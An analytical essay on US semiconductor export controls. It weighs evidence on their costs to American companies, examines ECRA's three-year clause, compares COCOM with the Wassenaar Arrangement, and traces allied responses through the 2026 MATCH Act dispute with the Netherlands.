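Andreas Schumacher reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He used the earnings calls of the 30 companies in a leading chip stock index to identify which ones the controls had affected. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls.

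After the Huawei listing in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at unaffected ones. After the controls of October 2022, research spending rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at unaffected ones.

Schumacher notes that the 2022 controls hit companies selling the advanced chips that the AI boom required, so their research budgets could have grown in spite of the controls. His sample includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, which leaves out any that had dropped out by then. And if uncertainty held back the whole industry, comparing affected companies with unaffected ones would not reveal it. The study is good evidence that leading chipmakers did not make the cuts to research, in absolute terms, that BCG had feared, but it does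 not show whether they would have spent more without the controls.

It also doesn't contradict the New York Fed study, since a company can lose sales and jobs without cutting its research budget. This makes the feared cycle, in which lost revenue leads to weaker products, less likely, at least for large companies in a booming market.

All these studies deal mainly with controls that the United States imposed alone. The United States was not alone in restricting trade with Russia in 2014. In *Collateral Damage*, Crozet and Hinz (2016) count 37 countries in the dispute with Moscow, including the European Union's members and Japan. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) used detailed export records to study how these restrictions affected American companies. The companies became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia, as intended. They also exported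 less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls.

The Russian case shows that controls can hurt American companies even when many allies take part. Allied support may stop a rival from taking the order, but the exporter still loses the customer. None of these studies compares the same control with and without allied support, so they cannot show how much of the cost comes from acting alone. The costs may be spreading, since Basker and Kamal found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

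### Are the costs worth paying?

Many supporters of controls accept that American companies lose money. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS took this position in *Back & Forth 5*, in a debate with Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study. Macchiavelli called the controls a self-inflicted wound that reduces American leverage and makes China more independent. Girishankar and Borman replied that what matters is how American companies stand relative to their competitors. They argued that losing a sale to Huawei does less harm than letting China reach the technological frontier sooner and then displace American products around the world.

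Girishankar and Borman added that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the current controls, and that Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips. That price suggests the controls made advanced chips harder to get. But Girishankar and Borman also want allies to close off other sources of supply, so their argument gives little support to acting alone.

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, considers smuggling and weak enforcement a greater problem than the possibility that export controls spur Chinese industry. He argues that Beijing already expects Washington to cut off its chip supply at any time, so relaxing the rules would not persuade it to stop building its own industry. Chinese companies still need American-designed chips. Huawei was expected to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which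 would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce.

Bresnick also points to Chinese military procurement documents that request American-designed chips. He acknowledges that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not require the most advanced chips. He recommends stricter controls and better enforcement to give the US military more time, but he does not estimate what these measures would cost American companies.

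Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, in November 2026, Scissors and Wong accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit (*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*). If they are right, American companies are giving up legal sales for a control that protects less than it could. Closing the loopholes would improve the protection, but the companies could also lose more sales.

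Two other assessments from 2026 recommend combining export controls with support for American industry. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Law professors Bloomfield and Gordon describe export controls as a tax on the companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead. They propose stricter controls along with tax credits for the industries that lose sales.

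Bloomfield and Gordon base their proposal on how research funding has changed since the Cold War. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of American research and development and was a major buyer of new technology, so companies had little reason to fight its export rules. By 2024 the government's share was 19 percent, and businesses paid for 75 percent. Many of those businesses depended on Chinese customers and lobbied to keep them. Bloomfield and Gordon think tax credits would weaken this lobbying pressure and make policy steadier, which would also reduce the uncertainty that worried Bown.

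Some critics object that makers of advanced chips already sell all they can produce, so losing China does not reduce their output. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run but argue that companies plan research around the size of their future market. TSMC's experience in 2020 supports the critics, since other customers were ready to use its capacity. The New York Fed study suggests that most suppliers have a harder time finding other buyers. A general tax credit could therefore overpay companies with full order books, and it would be better to base the payment on how easily a company can replace lost customers.

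Tax credits would also not stop buyers from turning to suppliers in other countries. The government could compensate GE for a lost engine order, but China could still buy from Rolls-Royce unless Britain agreed to stop the sale.

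## Could the 2018 law and international bodies win allied agreement?

Bown considered whether the United States could use the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 and the international bodies where governments coordinate export rules to get allies to match its controls. He thought it would be hard to win agreement through either on the controls the United States was likely to want.

### What Congress asked for

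ECRA, which has no expiry date, replaced a law that had lapsed in 2001. In the years between, presidents kept the dual-use rules in force through yearly executive orders under emergency powers. ECRA passed in August 2018 as part of a defence bill, with 87 votes in the Senate and 351 in the House, 131 of them from Democrats.

Congress also gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the new task of leading other agencies in identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" and of controlling those it found "essential to the national security of the United States." Bown objected that Congress let the administration decide what both phrases meant. After the steel tariffs, companies could not assume that the administration would read the law narrowly.

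In November 2018 BIS asked for public comment on 14 categories of technology, including AI, biotechnology, robotics, 3D printing and logistics. It then had to work out which products in these huge fields were dangerous. BIS recruited advisers from industry, universities and government, and later asked Congress for an 8 percent budget increase. Companies still worried that BIS would ignore them. Almost a year after the law took effect, Kevin Wolf, who had directed export control policy under Obama, told a Senate committee that many businesses were wondering how BIS would justify new controls.

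The law may even allow controls that have no military purpose. *Playing to Win*, a legal note in Duke University's law repository, concludes that BIS could restrict technology exports to counter Chinese economic coercion or the spread of China's authoritarian model. It cites the wording of the statutes and the deference that the executive traditionally receives in foreign affairs. This breadth is useful to American officials but makes it harder to assure an ally that a control is only about weapons.

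### Too broad or too slow?

Bown worried that BIS would control too much, but other critics have complained that it acts too slowly. When he wrote, BIS had been reviewing the 14 categories for more than a year, and its only new control on AI was the narrow rule on satellite imagery software.

Its later chip controls were far more precise than those categories. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia soon made versions that fell below the limits, and BIS took until October 2023 to revise them, as the trade lawyer David Levine describes in *Controlling for the Future* (2024). Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing any chips. The US government proposed a first step against this in January 2024, but BIS did not introduce a licence requirement aimed at such data centres until November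 2026.

Gregory Allen, a chip industry analyst, complained that Chinese customers constantly looked for loopholes, while the US government had shown it could update its controls only once a year. His remark appears in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the *Texas National Security Review* that compares today's controls with those of the Cold War. Staffing was part of the problem, since BIS had only three enforcement agents stationed in China in the summer of 2023, according to Levine.

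The two complaints are compatible. When a small office spends years reviewing whole fields of technology, companies remain uncertain and dangerous sales can continue. Precise limits would give companies more certainty, but they are easier to design products around, as Nvidia's redesign shows.

### The three-year clause

Bown writes that Congress required BIS to get other countries to adopt any new control, and that the United States should drop a control if they had not done so within three years. Section 1758(c), which he quotes in a footnote, is weaker. It requires the Secretary of State to propose each newly identified technology for the lists of the relevant international bodies. If a body has not listed the technology three years later, the agency head "may determine" whether the danger justifies keeping a control that only the United States applies.

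That passage doesn't require the control to end. The agency head can review the control and keep it, and the word "may" suggests that even the review is optional. The three years start with the proposal to the international body, so a late proposal gives Washington longer to act alone. The clause covers only technologies identified through the ECRA review, so it doesn't apply to measures such as the Entity List restrictions on Huawei.

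Congress recognised in section 1752 of the 2018 law that unilateral controls generally work less well on widely available goods, and that the government should limit their use. But the section is a statement of policy and sets no deadline.

Bown writes that under the 2018 law, a control that no ally adopted would end after about three years. The law's actual wording would allow the control to last indefinitely, which gives him more cause for concern than the rule he describes.

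### COCOM and the Toshiba affair

During the Cold War the United States coordinated its controls through COCOM, which began work in January 1950. Its first members were the United States and six Western European countries. Japan and nearly all the other NATO members joined later. COCOM had no treaty, and its members met in secret.

COCOM kept three lists. Members agreed not to sell communist countries anything on the munitions or atomic energy lists. The International List covered dual-use goods, which members could export under licence. Any member could veto adding a product to a list.

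In the early years Washington usually got its way, because Western Europe and Japan were recovering from the war and depended on American aid. By the 1980s, as Bown explains in his 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, these allies had leading manufacturers of their own and wanted a shorter list than the Americans did. Members could also request exceptions for particular sales. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, there were thousands of these each year in the 1970s. One allowed an American company to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

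COCOM's best-known failure involved Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned defence company. In 1981 a Soviet importer working with KGB agents approached Toshiba for machines that could cut, grind and polish large pieces of metal into submarine propellers. Toshiba supplied the machines and Kongsberg helped calibrate them. The resulting propellers were so quiet that Western navies had trouble tracking the submarines. Bown's 2020 paper describes the exports as propellers, but his 2023 essay explains that the companies sold the means of making them.

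When the sale became public in 1987, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. A Japanese court later fined Toshiba $15,000, while one estimate put the cost of developing new ways to track the submarines at $8 billion. Investigators found that Kongsberg had also worked with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain on potentially dangerous sales to the Soviets. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment.

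Congress responded in 1988 with a law that allowed the United States to punish foreign companies for future violations of COCOM rules, including by banning their products. Bown points out that because membership was voluntary, harsher penalties for breaking a rule would make allies less willing to accept it. The same law set up a process for removing many of the controls that COCOM partners had declined to adopt. This process came closer to the requirement Bown saw in ECRA than ECRA's own clause does.

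COCOM delayed Soviet access to Western technology but could not prevent it, even though the allies agreed on who the enemy was. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Defense Department later calculated that between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years.

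### Why Wassenaar is weaker

COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it soon afterwards. It has 42 participating countries, including Russia but not China. They share information and agree on control lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Adding an item to the lists still requires every country's consent.

A product has to meet four criteria to go on the dual-use list:

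- Countries outside the arrangement do not already supply it.
- Controlling its export can work in practice.
- Governments can describe it with a "clear and objective specification."
- No other control regime already covers it.

These criteria would exclude many of the controls Bown feared, including ones on technology China could easily buy elsewhere. But he also saw three ways Wassenaar would hinder a more ambitious American policy.

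Agreement through the Wassenaar Arrangement could come too late. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a product might become widely available before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could evaluate it and persuade 41 other governments to control it. Some of the technologies under review also did not fit Wassenaar's nine dual-use categories, and broad American definitions could fail to meet its requirement that controlled items be clearly specified.

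Bown's remaining objection was that Wassenaar's members had focused on keeping weapons and sensitive goods from rogue states, and had not agreed to treat China as a threat. To restrict sales to China, Washington would have to negotiate separately with the governments of the main suppliers.

In 2020 Bown mentioned Russia's membership in Wassenaar but did not include it among these three problems. It has since become one of the most serious. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that as relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many members imposed controls on it, but it could still veto what Wassenaar listed. In 2023 Bown gave Russia's membership as one reason why the arrangement was weaker than COCOM and unsuited to the new problems.

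The United States and its partners restricted exports to Russia without going through Wassenaar. BIS gave the partners a practical reason to join, since countries that adopted substantially similar rules avoided the new American controls on their foreign-made goods. It also made smaller concessions, and in February 2023 began identifying some restricted products by codes that matched those European governments used, so that both sides' rules would cover the same goods.

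### What happened after October 2022

Allied agreement on China was harder to win. Besides limiting chip sales, the October 2022 controls restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping Chinese companies make advanced chips. The Biden administration had sought support from Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the most important equipment, but went ahead without an agreement.

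Bown criticised this decision in January 2023, warning that Dutch and Japanese companies could take over the lost sales. He did not think Washington could solve the problem for long by extending its own rules to companies abroad. Japan and the Netherlands are democracies, so their leaders would have to convince voters that the controls served their countries' own security.

Bown proposed that the United States and its allies share more intelligence about the dangers of particular products. Much of it would come from the United States, but the allies could help stop American officials "from seeing threats that are not there." He also noted that government subsidies for new chip factories in America, Europe and Japan would create other customers for equipment makers that lost sales in China.

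He wrote in his essay that Dutch and Japanese agreement had "proved elusive," but the three governments reportedly reached a deal soon afterward, about three months after the American announcement. By the spring of 2023, both allies had announced their own controls.

As Bown predicted, Washington had to negotiate with the main suppliers outside Wassenaar. But it won their agreement after acting alone, which complicates another of his predictions, because a unilateral control can be a first step toward agreement as well as a failure of diplomacy. Because Washington acted first, Chinese companies had months to stockpile equipment and chips before the allies announced their own controls. COCOM avoided this delay because its decisions applied to all its members at once.

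The allies' controls also did not match the American ones. Japan avoided naming China as the target and resisted extending its controls to chemicals. South Korean companies cut their exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but their government passed no export control law of its own. The United States made exceptions to its own rules, allowing Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to keep supplying their factories in China with restricted equipment below the most advanced level.

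### Are the allies on board?

Levine was optimistic in mid-2024. He called the coordination over Russia and China unprecedented in the past 25 years and thought that allies seemed "on-board" with the goals behind the controls. His best evidence is that Japan and the Netherlands had accepted real restrictions on some of their most valuable exports. But he also cited reports that allies had responded coolly to American requests for further restrictions, including that ASML stop servicing equipment already in China. He also warned that American officials caused cynicism when they justified the controls as a way to slow China down, a much wider aim than denying it particular weapons.

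*Hard Then, Harder Now* is more doubtful that cooperation will last. COCOM's members faced a Soviet threat that most of them considered urgent, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of their trade. China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany, and it is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The study predicts that American controls will keep expanding and that each expansion will make allies less willing to enforce them.

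Levine and the study largely agree on what allies had done by 2024, but Levine sees it as the start of closer cooperation, while the study sees it as close to the limit of what allies would do. Levine wrote before Trump's second term, and most of what has happened since fits the study's view better, though allies have not given up on working with Washington.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, on terms that varied by country group. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, as Morrison Foerster explain.

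The same November rule introduced the licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, and to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule but says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

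The US government wants these countries to stop companies from passing chips on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under US export rules. The announcement followed reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

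The first responses were cautious, as Angelica Ang reported for *Fortune* in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). Singapore defended its reputation and said it was discussing the details with American officials. Indonesia began consulting its industry. A Thai vice minister said that Thailand did not want to be a stop on the route to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks without the chips. These governments may well help against smuggling under threat of penalties, but that would not mean they accept the American view of China.

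The Dutch government has been more openly hostile to American pressure, though it cooperates in other areas. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. That same week the Dutch were lobbying Washington against a bill that threatened ASML's sales to China, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

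The bill, called the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment or face American restrictions on their companies. It would cover older ASML machines that China can still buy and the servicing of machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026).

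The MATCH Act would reverse the approach in ECRA, the 2018 law, under which officials propose a control to other governments and may reconsider it if three years pass without agreement. Under the MATCH Act, an ally that disagreed would have about five months before the United States imposed the control on the ally's companies anyway. Congress is considering the bill after the administration relaxed its own licensing policy for some advanced chips sold to China, which makes the US demand harder for allied governments to defend at home.

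Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that Dutch officials called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill from passing. If it becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters.
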